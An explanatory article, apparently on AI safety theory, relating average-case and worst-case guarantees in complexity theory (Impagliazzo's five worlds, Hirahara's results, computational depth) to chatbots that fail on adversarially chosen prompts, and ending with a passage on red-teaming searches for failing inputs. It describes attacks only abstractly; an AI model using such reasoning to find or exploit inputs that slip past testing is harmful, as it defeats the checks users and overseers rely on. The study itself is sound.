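# When safety guarantees that hold on average fail under adversarially chosen inputs

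## What it means to be safe on average and who chooses the input

A system can behave well almost all the time and still behave badly on some inputs. How much those inputs matter depends on who chooses them. When inputs arrive by chance, the system fails only as often as the bad ones come up, but someone who wants it to fail may need only one. Computer scientists therefore distinguish between an average-case guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure when inputs arrive with stated probabilities, and a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input, whoever chose it. The difference is easy to overlook with a product such as a chatbot, because most evidence about it comes from ordinary prompts, while some of its users are trying to make it fail.

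Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, trace the question of average-case difficulty to the 1970s, when cryptographers needed problems that are hard on nearly every random instance and algorithm designers wanted methods that work on typical instances of problems nobody could solve in general. In 1986, Leonid Levin's two-page paper *Average Case Complete Problems* laid the foundations of a general theory. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the possible answers into five hypothetical worlds and urged colleagues to find out which one we live in. Paul Christiano brought the distinction between average-case and worst-case performance into AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In a 2018 post, he argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for systems that could do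 irreversible damage.

### The failure set and the two guarantees

Write X for the input space, meaning everything the system could receive. For a chatbot that is every string of text up to some maximum length. The failure set B is the part of X on which the system behaves unacceptably. A distribution D gives each input x a probability D(x), and the deployment distribution is the one with which inputs arrive in ordinary use. The failure rate under D is the total probability of the failure set:

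D(B) = the sum of D(x) over all x in B.

| | Average-case guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | D(B) ≤ ε, for one stated D and a small ε | B is empty |
| Inputs covered | Typical draws from D | Every x in X |
| Effect of one known failing input | None, the statement can stay true | The statement is false |

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion prompts a day and fails on one in a million. It will fail about 1,000 times a day, mostly for users who did nothing to cause it. Suppose one person then learns a prompt that makes it fail. That person can send the prompt all day, and the chatbot will fail every time. The chatbot has not changed, and the one-in-a-million rate is still correct for everyone else.

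A low failure rate also doesn't mean that few inputs fail. If D is uniform over all 100-bit strings, a failure rate of one in a million means that about 10²⁴ strings fail. If D is uneven, even more can fail, because inputs with probability zero don't count toward the failure rate. Without raising D(B), a chatbot could fail on every prompt in a language that none of its current users write.

A language model may answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next, so the definition also has to account for randomness inside the system. Bogdanov and Trevisan count an input as bad if the algorithm errs on it with probability at least 1/4 over its own coin tosses, and then bound the probability of meeting a bad input. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes errors on a good input as rare as you like, but gives no such guarantee on a bad one. For harmful behaviour a threshold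 of 1/4 would be far too lax, since an adversary can also repeat a prompt. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

### How far an average guarantee carries

Say the guarantee holds for D and the system then meets a different distribution D′. Suppose the new distribution gives no input more than c times its old probability, so that D′(x) ≤ c·D(x) for every x. Adding up over the failure set gives

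D′(B) ≤ c·D(B).

The failure rate grows at most c-fold. With c = 1,000, a rate of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand, which at a billion prompts a day means up to a million failures instead of a thousand. That may be intolerable, but the increase is still bounded. The derivation requires no information about the system or about which inputs lie in B. No proof can tighten the bound when c·D(B) is at most 1, because a shift could multiply the probability of each failing input by exactly c and lower the probability of harmless inputs to compensate.

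If an adversary always chooses one failing input x*, then D′(x*) = 1, and the condition holds only if c is at least 1/D(x*). Since x* belongs to B, D(x*) is at most D(B), so c·D(B) is at least 1. The rule then guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 100%. In the example, c would have to be at least a million. For a prompt that ordinary users would send once in 10³⁰ times, c would have to be at least 10³⁰, and for a prompt they would never send, no finite c is large enough.

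An additive bound also holds. If the total variation distance between D and D′ (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs) is at most δ, then D′(B) ≤ D(B) + δ. This bound helps little when failures are rare, because a 1% shift in traffic could raise the failure rate from one in a million to just over one in a hundred.

Complexity theory uses the c-fold condition under the name "domination". Levin let c grow as a fixed power of the input length and used the condition to control translations from one problem into another. A translation is useless if it turns common instances of the first problem into instances of the second that are so rare that an algorithm can fail on them and still meet its average-case guarantee. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that the argument needs only a notion of a "bad" input, whether bad means slow or wrong. The argument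 therefore applies equally well when "bad" means harmful.

The algorithms in this theory often let the user choose the failure probability δ, and their running time grows only polynomially in 1/δ. Someone who expects a shift of size c can therefore set the failure probability to δ/c beforehand and accept the longer running time. A deployed chatbot with a measured failure rate of one in a million has no comparable setting for lowering that rate.

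Learning theorists use the same rule to describe a constrained adversary. In the model of *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (2024), the adversary picks a new distribution each round, but may give no event more than its base probability divided by a number σ. This is the c-fold condition with c = 1/σ. At σ = 1 the adversary has no freedom, and as σ goes to 0 it becomes completely free, as *Online Learning of Pure States is as Hard as Mixed States* (2025) notes. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, loosen the condition further. They let the new probability be any function of the old one that goes to zero along with it, and in one version they impose this only on the sets of inputs where the learner's candidate rules disagree. The analogue for safety would be a limit on the failure set alone, which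 is all the derivation above used, but anyone able to check such a limit directly would already know a good deal about B.

### Three ways the inputs can change

Natural shift happens when the world changes, such as when the seasons turn, news breaks, or a product gains users in a new country. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of weather, where today's pattern affects tomorrow's, and disease, where new infections depend on past ones. Nobody chooses these inputs to land in the failure set. The c-fold rule suits this case best, though c can still be enormous. For example, prompts about a news event had almost no probability the week before it happened. The system may often fail on new inputs at about the same rate as on old ones, but that is an assumption about the system and does not follow from the c-fold rule.

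Inputs in use differ from test inputs from the first day. The testers drew their inputs from some distribution T and measured the failure rate T(B), but people want to know D(B), the failure rate in use. If no test prompt ran to more than 2,000 words and customers then paste in whole books, those inputs had probability zero under T. No value of c then connects the two distributions, even though no one is acting maliciously.

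Deliberate changes to the input differ in kind from other changes because an adversary targets the inputs on which the system fails. Blanchard and Kpotufe distinguish an oblivious adversary, who fixes the whole sequence of distributions in advance, from an adaptive one, who chooses each distribution based on what the learner has done so far. They also place all these cases on one scale, according to the set of distributions the environment may choose from. The scale runs from a set with one distribution, which is ordinary statistics, to the set of all distributions, which leaves the adversary unrestricted.

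The size of a distribution shift is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A huge natural shift may leave the failure rate unchanged. One malicious user among millions barely changes the deployment distribution, but the system can fail on every input that user sends.

### Efficient computation and hard problems

The adversary with the single prompt already had it, but most adversaries must use computation to find one. Complexity theory addresses how much computation this takes, though some of its terms need defining first.

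An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n² or n³, with coin tosses allowed. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, without coin tosses, on every input. The class NP contains those where each "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of the variables. Checking one setting is quick, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ settings. SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody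 has proved it.

That belief concerns the worst case. Levin and Venkatesan observe in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem* that NP-complete problems should be hard on some instances, but that those instances may be extremely rare.

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to problems that alternate "there is" and "for every". Impagliazzo's example, from chip design, is deciding whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output as a given one for every input. Safety questions have similar forms. Deciding whether there is an input on which a system fails has the form of an NP problem if failures can be checked efficiently. Deciding whether there is a small repair that prevents failure on every input is one level higher. An efficient worst-case algorithm for NP would make every problem in the hierarchy efficiently solvable in the worst case. It is still unknown whether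 efficient average-case algorithms for the hierarchy would give efficient worst-case ones. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, treat resolving this as a necessary step before resolving the same question for NP.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. The best-known candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is quick, while recovering the primes from the product seems to take far too long. Impagliazzo warned that confidence in such candidates rests on long research having found no good way to invert them. Most of cryptography needs a one-way function, and the defender wants the attacker's problem to be hard nearly always. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount an early observation by the cryptographer Adi Shamir that a system is broken if an attack is quick on two thirds of the keys, even if it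 is so slow on the rest that its average running time is terrible. The modern definition therefore requires every efficient attack to fail on all but a vanishing fraction of random instances.

### An adversary who has to search

If the adversary is just an efficient program, its outputs over many runs form a samplable distribution, meaning one that an efficient program can draw from. A claim that the failure rate is tiny on every samplable distribution therefore covers every efficient adversary. Levin had already described random NP problems in similar terms, as "fair games" between suppliers of questions and suppliers of answers, provided that both sides are efficient.

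Levin's own class of distributions was narrower, because it required an efficient way to compute the total probability of all inputs up to a given one in a fixed order. In *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989) called this his most controversial definition. They proposed the samplable distributions as a wider family of natural distributions, although they worried that some were too complicated. The wider class has since become the usual one. Bogdanov and Trevisan think a case can be made that any distribution found in nature is samplable, and Voitovych and colleagues call it a tacit assumption of the natural sciences that simple, efficient mechanisms govern natural processes. If so, the class includes both the distributions that arise in nature and those an attacker could generate on an ordinary computer.

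Requiring safety on average under every distribution is equivalent to requiring it in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain this with a proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that needs only one distribution, in which a string's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. If an algorithm errs on any input of length n, a very short program can find the first such input by going through the inputs of that length in order. That input therefore has a short description, and so a probability higher than 1/n³ once n is large. An algorithm with an error rate below 1/n³ under this distribution therefore cannot err on any long input. No efficient program can sample from this distribution, so the proof does not show that safety on average under every efficiently samplable distribution is also equivalent to worst-case safety.

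Voitovych and colleagues give a more tractable version of it, a single distribution that an efficient program can sample and that in a certain sense dominates every distribution that can be sampled within a given polynomial time. A guarantee that relies on this distribution gets weaker as the shortest fast program for the process in question gets longer. A source that emits one long, patternless failing prompt has no short program, so the guarantee for that source is very weak.

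A samplable distribution is generated by a single program that must handle every input length, and such a program can store failing inputs for only finitely many lengths. But an attacker on a deployed system can copy a working prompt from a website without searching for one. Theorists model this by giving the program extra information, called advice, for each input length. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022), for instance, works with distributions of this kind. A leaked prompt is advice in this sense, so limiting the adversary's computing time gives little protection unless the adversary's information is also limited.

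### Algorithms that err and algorithms that say "I don't know"

An algorithm can fall short on a rare input in two ways, and Hirahara and Santhanam give them plain names. An error-prone average-case algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − δ over inputs from D, and on the remaining inputs it may output anything. An errorless one never gives a wrong answer on any input. It may answer "I don't know", with probability at most δ over inputs from D. (If it tosses coins, "never" means except with small probability over the tosses, on every input.)

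Errorless algorithms arise naturally from putting a time limit on slow ones. The mean running time is a poor measure of speed because squaring every running time can turn a polynomial mean into an exponential one. Suppose an algorithm needs n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it needs 2ⁿ. Over 2ⁿ equally likely inputs, the mean is about n² + 1, but if every running time is squared, that single input pushes the mean past 2ⁿ. Levin's definition avoids this by requiring the probability of a run longer than t steps to be at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some ε > 0. An algorithm that meets this definition becomes errorless if it is stopped after a suitable time and made to print "I don't know". Bogdanov and Trevisan also prove the converse, by rerunning an errorless algorithm with smaller and smaller δ until it gives an answer. Impagliazzo interprets the definition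 as a limit on the person who sets the problems. Finding an instance that takes more than t steps by drawing at random itself takes time that grows as a power of t, so on this reading the poser has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

An errorless algorithm's guarantee is worst-case for wrong answers and average-case for usefulness. Under the c-fold rule, with δ at 1% and a shift of c = 10, up to 10% of inputs may get "I don't know", but none get a wrong answer. An adversary who can choose any input can make this algorithm abstain every time, but could make an error-prone algorithm answer wrongly every time. The errorless algorithm's advantage depends on abstention being acceptable. For a program steering a car at speed, "I don't know" may belong in the failure set too.

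It is easy to turn an errorless algorithm into an error-prone one by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess. Impagliazzo asked in 1995 whether the reverse is possible for NP, and the question is still open. Hirahara and Santhanam proved that errorless and error-prone hardness are equivalent for problems in P when the solvers are circuits of very small depth. For NP, they showed that a broad kind of conversion exists if and only if there is a certain kind of instance checker, a program that uses another program's answers but avoids errors when those answers are wrong.

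*Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) shows that the distinction between errorless algorithms and algorithms that may err matters a great deal for a problem about the shortest descriptions of strings. The problem is hard on average for efficient errorless algorithms exactly when some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient algorithm, which is a purely worst-case statement. It is hard on average for efficient algorithms that may err exactly when there are one-way functions (in a slightly weakened sense that requires them to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths).

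## Whether being easy on every realistic distribution implies being easy on every input

A guarantee that holds on average under every samplable distribution covers every efficient adversary, so it looks almost as strong as a worst-case guarantee. Complexity theorists have studied whether the two are equivalent mainly for NP. Suppose every problem in NP is easy on average for errorless algorithms under every samplable distribution. It is still unknown whether every problem in NP must then be easy on every input, which would mean P = NP. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) ranks this among the four central questions of complexity theory and cryptography.

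### Impagliazzo's five worlds

The other three questions on the list are whether P differs from NP, whether average-case hardness in NP would yield a one-way function, and whether a one-way function would yield public-key cryptography. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The possible answers give the five worlds Impagliazzo described in 1995.

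| World | NP easy on every input | NP easy on average under every samplable distribution | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heuristica | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pessiland | No | No | No | No |
| Minicrypt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In Heuristica, hard inputs exist, but efficient programs can produce them only rarely. Suppose the operator of a power grid wants to know whether some short sequence of switching errors would cause a blackout from a given state of the grid. This is an NP problem if a simulator can quickly check a proposed sequence. In Heuristica, the operator could have a program that answers correctly on all but a tiny, adjustable share of the states that a given efficient process produces, and outputs "I don't know" on the rest. The process could be the ordinary running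 of the grid or a saboteur's software. Some states would still defeat the program, but they would almost never come up. Average-case assurance would therefore be enough in Heuristica, at least against adversaries who have to compute their attacks.

Even there, it matters whether the program or the sampler is chosen first. The operator's program is built for samplers that run within some polynomial time limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover a saboteur who can compute for much longer. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails often on some samplable distribution, as the next section explains, but the sampler may depend on the algorithm and take longer to run.

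Most theorists doubt that we live in Heuristica. Bogdanov and Trevisan believe that one-way functions exist, which would rule out Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, but nobody has proved that they exist. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow described P versus NP as still open on December 3, 2026, and predicted that no human or machine would prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. He also pointed out that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

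Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world that has the benefits of P = NP but keeps cryptography intact. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, he argued that AI is bringing that world closer, and asked what P = NP would still add apart from breaking codes. For ordinary users, Optiland resembles Heuristica, since the inputs they meet are easy in both. But it is much worse than Heuristica for anyone relying on an average-case guarantee against an adversary. Because cryptography works in Optiland, an ordinary computer can generate hard instances in a fraction of a second, so good performance on everyday inputs is no evidence that a system will handle inputs an adversary chooses.

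### Why uniform inputs are enough

Heuristica requires NP to be easy under every samplable distribution, including those designed by an adversary. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if every problem in NP is easy on average under the uniform distribution, where all inputs of a given length are equally likely, then every problem in NP is easy on average under every samplable distribution.

The proof encodes a sampled input so that it looks uniformly random. If a sampler for an NP problem tosses m coins and outputs a particular input x with probability 2^−k, then about 2^(m−k) of the possible coin sequences lead to x. We pick two random hash functions, which scramble long strings into short fingerprints. The first maps x to a fingerprint of slightly more than k bits. The second maps coin sequences to fingerprints of slightly fewer than m − k bits, and we choose a random target value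 for these fingerprints.

The new problem is to find a coin sequence that hits the target and leads to an input with the same fingerprint as x, together with a proof that the answer for this input is "yes". The target and the fingerprint together fix slightly more than m bits, so hardly any coin sequence meets both conditions by chance. The sequences that meet both are usually among the many that lead to x, so solving the new problem usually solves x.

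The new problem is also in NP, and no fingerprint is much more probable than it would be under the uniform distribution, so the c-fold rule applies with a modest c. An algorithm that succeeds on nearly all uniform inputs therefore also succeeds on nearly all disguised ones. The algorithm doesn't need to be given k, because it can try every value up to m and check any proof it finds.

This argument needs an algorithm that finds proofs, not just one that answers yes or no. Ben-David and colleagues had already shown that if every yes-or-no problem in NP is easy on uniform inputs, finding the proofs is easy too. Bogdanov and Trevisan note a technical flaw in the published reduction, which does not preserve Levin's own notion of ease on average. A different, unpublished proof by Impagliazzo and Levin does preserve it.

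An adversary who wants hard NP instances therefore gains nothing fundamental from a clever choice of distribution. But the theorem compares whole collections of problems. Its proof converts one problem under a strange distribution into a different problem under the uniform distribution, so SAT being easy on random formulas does not imply that it is easy on the formulas an adversary would generate. For the same reason, testing a chatbot on random strings would reveal little about how it handles other inputs.

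### The universal distribution and computational depth

Li and Vitányi proved that average-case and worst-case ease coincide under the universal distribution, which is defined using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, however long the program takes to run. The universal distribution gives x a probability of about 2^−K(x). Up to a constant factor, this is also the chance that a computer prints x when coin tosses choose the bits of its program.

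For any distribution D that a program can compute, D(x) is at most c times the universal probability of x, for some constant c. An average-case guarantee under the universal distribution therefore also holds under every such D, weakened by at most a factor of c. However, no program can sample from the universal distribution, because some short programs run for longer than any limit one could set in advance.

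With a time limit, sampling becomes possible. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Antunes and Fortnow (2005) describe a simple sampler in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*. It picks a length n with probability proportional to 1/n², picks a program length j between 1 and n, generates a j-bit program by tossing coins, runs it for t(n) steps, and outputs the result if it has length n. The sampler outputs a string x of length n with probability at least about 2^−K^t(x)/n³.

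The time limit can make a string's shortest program much longer. The difference K^t(x) − K(x) is the string's computational depth. Take strings of a million bits and a limit of n² steps, or 10¹²:

- A million zeros have a very short program, which also runs quickly. Both measures are tiny, so the depth is close to zero.
- A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits, and a program that contains the string and prints it is fast. Both measures are close to a million, so the depth is again close to zero.
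- Now consider the first string, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than 999,000 bits can print within 10¹² steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer short programs than strings. A short program can find it by running every program of under 999,000 bits for 10¹² steps each, so K(x) is small, perhaps a few thousand bits at most. But K^t(x) is at least 999,000 by construction, so the depth is nearly a million.

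A string is shallow if it is simple or random. Deep strings have a pattern that only a very long computation can produce.

Antunes and Fortnow proved that depth limits how slow an average-case algorithm can be. Under a hardness assumption, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial p, its running time on every input x of length n is at most

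2^O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log n).

Here O(…) means at most a constant times the quantity in brackets. On every shallow input, the bound is polynomial in n. On the third string above, the bound allows a running time exponential in nearly a million. The algorithm may be faster on such a string, but its average-case guarantee does not ensure this.

A short calculation for uniform inputs shows why depth is the right measure. Every string of n bits has a fast program of about n bits, so a string can have depth d only if K(x) is at most about n − d. There are about 2^(n−d) programs that short, so a random string has depth d or more with probability around 2^−d. An algorithm can take 2^d steps, or a fixed small power of 2^d, on inputs that rare and still be efficient in Levin's sense.

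For other samplable distributions, the argument also needs x to have a fast program of about k bits whenever an efficient sampler outputs x with probability 2^−k. This is a theorem when programs have no time limit, but with a limit, many long programs could conceivably print x quickly while no short one does. The hardness assumption rules this out. The 2005 version assumes that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of exponential size, even when the circuits include gates that solve problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2009) assumes only that exponential time cannot be simulated in subexponential memory, even if the simulation has to work at only infinitely many input lengths.

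In 2022, Zhenjian Lu, Igor Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved the link between probability and short programs without the assumption, by slightly changing the measure of program length. Their programs may read a shared string of random bits, and a length s counts only if, for at least two thirds of the random strings, some program of s bits prints x in time.

Inputs that slow such an algorithm are therefore hard for an adversary to find. They are deep strings, which an efficient sampler outputs only rarely, though an adversary could still receive one as advice.

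### Why the direct proofs fail

The obvious way to rule out Heuristica would be a reduction, a program that uses an average-case solver to solve any instance of an NP-complete problem. One example is a random self-reduction, which solves any given input by running the solver on random-looking inputs and combining the answers. This approach works for some larger classes, such as PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If PSPACE is easy on average under samplable distributions, it is easy on every input.

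For NP, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow found a serious obstacle in 1993. Suppose SAT had a nonadaptive random self-reduction, meaning one that fixes all its questions before seeing any answers. Then a prover could convince a skeptic that a formula has no satisfying assignment, even though no general short proof of this is known. The skeptic runs the reduction many times and gives the prover all the questions, which are themselves formulas. The prover marks the satisfiable ones and gives a satisfying assignment for each.

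The prover can't pass off an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, so it can lie only by leaving a satisfiable formula unmarked. But the questions look random, so a skeptic who knows what share of random questions is satisfiable will notice if too few are marked. So nearly all the answers must be right, and the reduction converts them into a correct verdict on the original formula. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, given one extra number for each input length. That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to a fixed level, which few theorists believe possible.

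In 2003 Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the obstacle to every nonadaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to an NP problem under a samplable distribution. The obstacle does not rule out such reductions from problems that are probably easier than NP-complete ones. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that one NP problem is hard on average if a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard in the worst case. The lattice problems used in this kind of cryptography have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers, so a nonadaptive reduction from them would not have the same unlikely consequence.

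Another approach would be to start with any function that is hard in the worst case and use it to build a function in the polynomial hierarchy that is hard on average. Emanuele Viola proved that a general construction of this kind would give such a function unconditionally. As Hirahara points out, proving that such a construction exists is therefore at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

Many proofs in complexity theory relativize, meaning that they remain valid if every program gets access to the same oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed type of question in a single step. In 2011, Impagliazzo constructed an oracle that makes NP easy on average while some NP problems still need time 2^(n^α) in the worst case, for some constant α > 0. A relativizing proof therefore cannot rule out Heuristica, or even show that if NP is easy on average, its worst-case time falls below 2^(n^α).

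### From average-case ease to slightly faster worst-case algorithms

If NP is easy on average, then every NP problem has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n), where n is the input length in bits. This is not hard to show, but for decades nobody could prove a substantially better bound, even under the stronger assumption that the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average. In 2021 Hirahara proved that, under this stronger assumption, every problem in the hierarchy has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n).

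The computational depth of an input x is central to the proof. For a time limit t and a suitable polynomial p, the depth d is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, minus the length of the shortest one that prints it within p(t) steps. Hirahara used the average-case assumption to build an algorithm that decides x in time about 2^O(d), multiplied by a polynomial in t. The remaining task is to find a t for which d is small.

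To find it, start with t near n and repeatedly raise the limit from t to p(t). Since about n bits are enough to write x out in full, all the rounds together can save at most about n bits. After ε·log n rounds, for a small constant ε, at least one round must have saved at most n/(ε·log n) bits, and the algorithm for that round takes time 2^O(n/log n). Many more rounds would not help, because the limit grows too fast. If p(t) = t^c, the limit after k rounds is n^(c^k), which stays below 2^(n/log n) only while k is at most a small multiple of log n.

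For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the exponent drops from about 1,000,000 to about 50,000, ignoring constants. No computer could finish running either algorithm. The theorem matters because it proves a connection that known barriers had seemed to rule out. The proof avoids those barriers because it treats the average-case solver as a program with a known running time and composes it with itself about log n times, whereas a conventional reduction would work with any solver, however slow. The proof also uses an ingredient that does not relativize, and its time bound is in any case too weak to contradict Impagliazzo's oracle.

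Hirahara obtained two narrower results for NP alone. If NP is easy on average, the bound 2^O(n/log n) holds for NP problems in which every "yes" input has exactly one proof. The same bound holds for all of NP under the stronger assumption that one can efficiently compute, for each input, an upper limit on the average-case algorithm's running time. A user could then tell before running the algorithm which inputs might take too long. If the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, algorithms with this property exist for it without a further assumption.

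### What remains between the two guarantees

Hirahara's theorem stops well short of polynomial time. In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues proved that closing the gap for the polynomial hierarchy is equivalent to solving one specific problem about short programs. The input is a string x of length n, a program size s and a time limit t. An algorithm has to tell apart two kinds of strings: those that some program of s bits prints within t steps, and those that no program of roughly s bits prints even with extra time. (The programs may use shared random bits and an oracle for a problem in the hierarchy.)

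The answer depends on how much time the definition allows beyond t. The standard version allows up to a polynomial in t, while the mild version allows only t plus a polynomial in n. If n = 1,000, t = 10¹² and the polynomial is squaring, the standard version lets the algorithm answer either way when the string's short program needs between 10¹² and 10²⁴ steps. The mild version allows this only between 10¹² and 10¹² + 10⁶ steps, so the algorithm's answers must be far more precise.

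Goldberg and colleagues showed that the standard version has an efficient algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version exactly when the hierarchy is easy on every input. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy is therefore equivalent to showing that an efficient algorithm for the standard version would yield one for the mild version. They also constructed an oracle under which the standard version is easy but the mild version is hard, so a proof would again need techniques that do not relativize. If the algorithms only have to work on average, the extra time makes no difference, and the problem is just as easy with no gap.

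Even if Heuristica were ruled out, we could still live in Pessiland, where efficient programs can generate hard problems but cannot generate them together with their solutions. A tester in Pessiland could produce inputs on which every efficient system fails, but would have no general way to produce the correct answers along with them. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, also mention the name "Learnabilica" for this world, because many learning tasks would have efficient average-case algorithms there.

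Their paper describes Pessiland in terms of one such task, estimating the length of the shortest program that predicts most labels in a stream of labelled examples. The difficulty depends on ℓ, the length of the hint a sampler would need to produce an example. For examples labelled by a random function, ℓ is 1, because one bit supplies the label, even though writing down the function would take about 2ⁿ bits. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the program length to within a factor slightly less than ℓ. One-way functions exist exactly when the estimate is hard even to within a factor of a certain constant times ℓ.

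Pessiland therefore exists only if the difficulty of the task changes between two nearly equal levels of precision. The paper presents this as an intuitive sign that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but not that a proof is near. Its hardness result comes from an NP-completeness argument, and extending that argument further would have a consequence most theorists consider implausible.

### The AI proofs of 2026

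AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but not this one. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7, and none of the titles concerns the average-case complexity of NP. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. The result concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials, and it leaves open whether hard NP inputs are ever easy to find.

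The result closest to Hirahara's theorem is OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a version of SAT with three variables in each clause, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes less time, about 2^O(n·log log n/√log n). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, explains that this does not extend to NP in general, because translating other NP problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears.

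By the contrapositive of Hirahara's theorem, the polynomial hierarchy is hard on average if some problem in it needs more than 2^O(n/log n) steps. The algorithm did not bring the whole hierarchy below that bound, which would have made this implication vacuous. SAT was never a candidate for such a hard problem, because writing down a 3-SAT formula with m clauses takes about m·log m bits, so trying every assignment already takes only 2^O(n/log n) steps when n counts bits. Hirahara suggests other candidates, such as versions of the problem of finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function.

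### From classes of problems to one trained model

All these theorems concern whether every problem in a class has some algorithm that solves it. A chatbot with a low failure rate in deployment is one algorithm for one task under one distribution, which is far less than Hirahara's theorem assumes. Neither a proof that Heuristica does not exist nor a proof that P = NP would therefore turn the chatbot's good record into a worst-case guarantee. If P = NP, better algorithms would exist for many tasks, but the chatbot would keep the same weights and fail on the same inputs until someone replaced it.

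Hardness results don't settle whether a particular model must fail, either. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity that to prove P ≠ NP, one would have to show that every possible set of neural-network weights fails on a problem like Clique (his example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other). Such a proof would apply to every efficient model, but only on tasks as hard as Clique. Refusing to give out dangerous instructions may be an easier task, and a model's failures at it may come from its training. More training might then remove them without contradicting any theorem about NP.

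Even for NP-hard tasks, average-case complexity theory gives little information about which inputs are hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that if NP is hard on average, every NP-hard problem is hard under some samplable distribution, but that distribution is very unnatural. They found that the theory was of little use for SAT on the kinds of formulas that arise in practice.

The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real systems may never receive inputs long enough for the difference to appear. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is an extreme case. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

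## Whether an efficient search can find the failures that exist

In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make a system fail, either by hand or with programs. Finding none is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any failures that existed. Some failures may be impossible for any efficient search to find. An attacker with the same resources could not find them either, but an attacker who knows something the testers don't might be able to trigger them at will.

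Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm that tries to solve SAT often errs on some samplable distribution. Their proof shows how to build the sampler from the algorithm's code, which helps a tester find the failures.

### Using an algorithm to find its own errors

Suppose an efficient algorithm A takes a formula and outputs "yes" or "no" as its guess at whether the formula is satisfiable. Suppose also, for now, that A uses no randomness. A bare "yes" or "no" is hard to check, so Gutfreund and colleagues wrap A in a program S that searches for a satisfying assignment. S first runs A on the whole formula and outputs "no" if A does. Otherwise, S sets the first variable to true, then to false, and runs A on each of the two simpler formulas. It keeps one for which A outputs "yes" and repeats the step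 with the next variable. Once every variable has a value, S checks whether the assignment satisfies the original formula.

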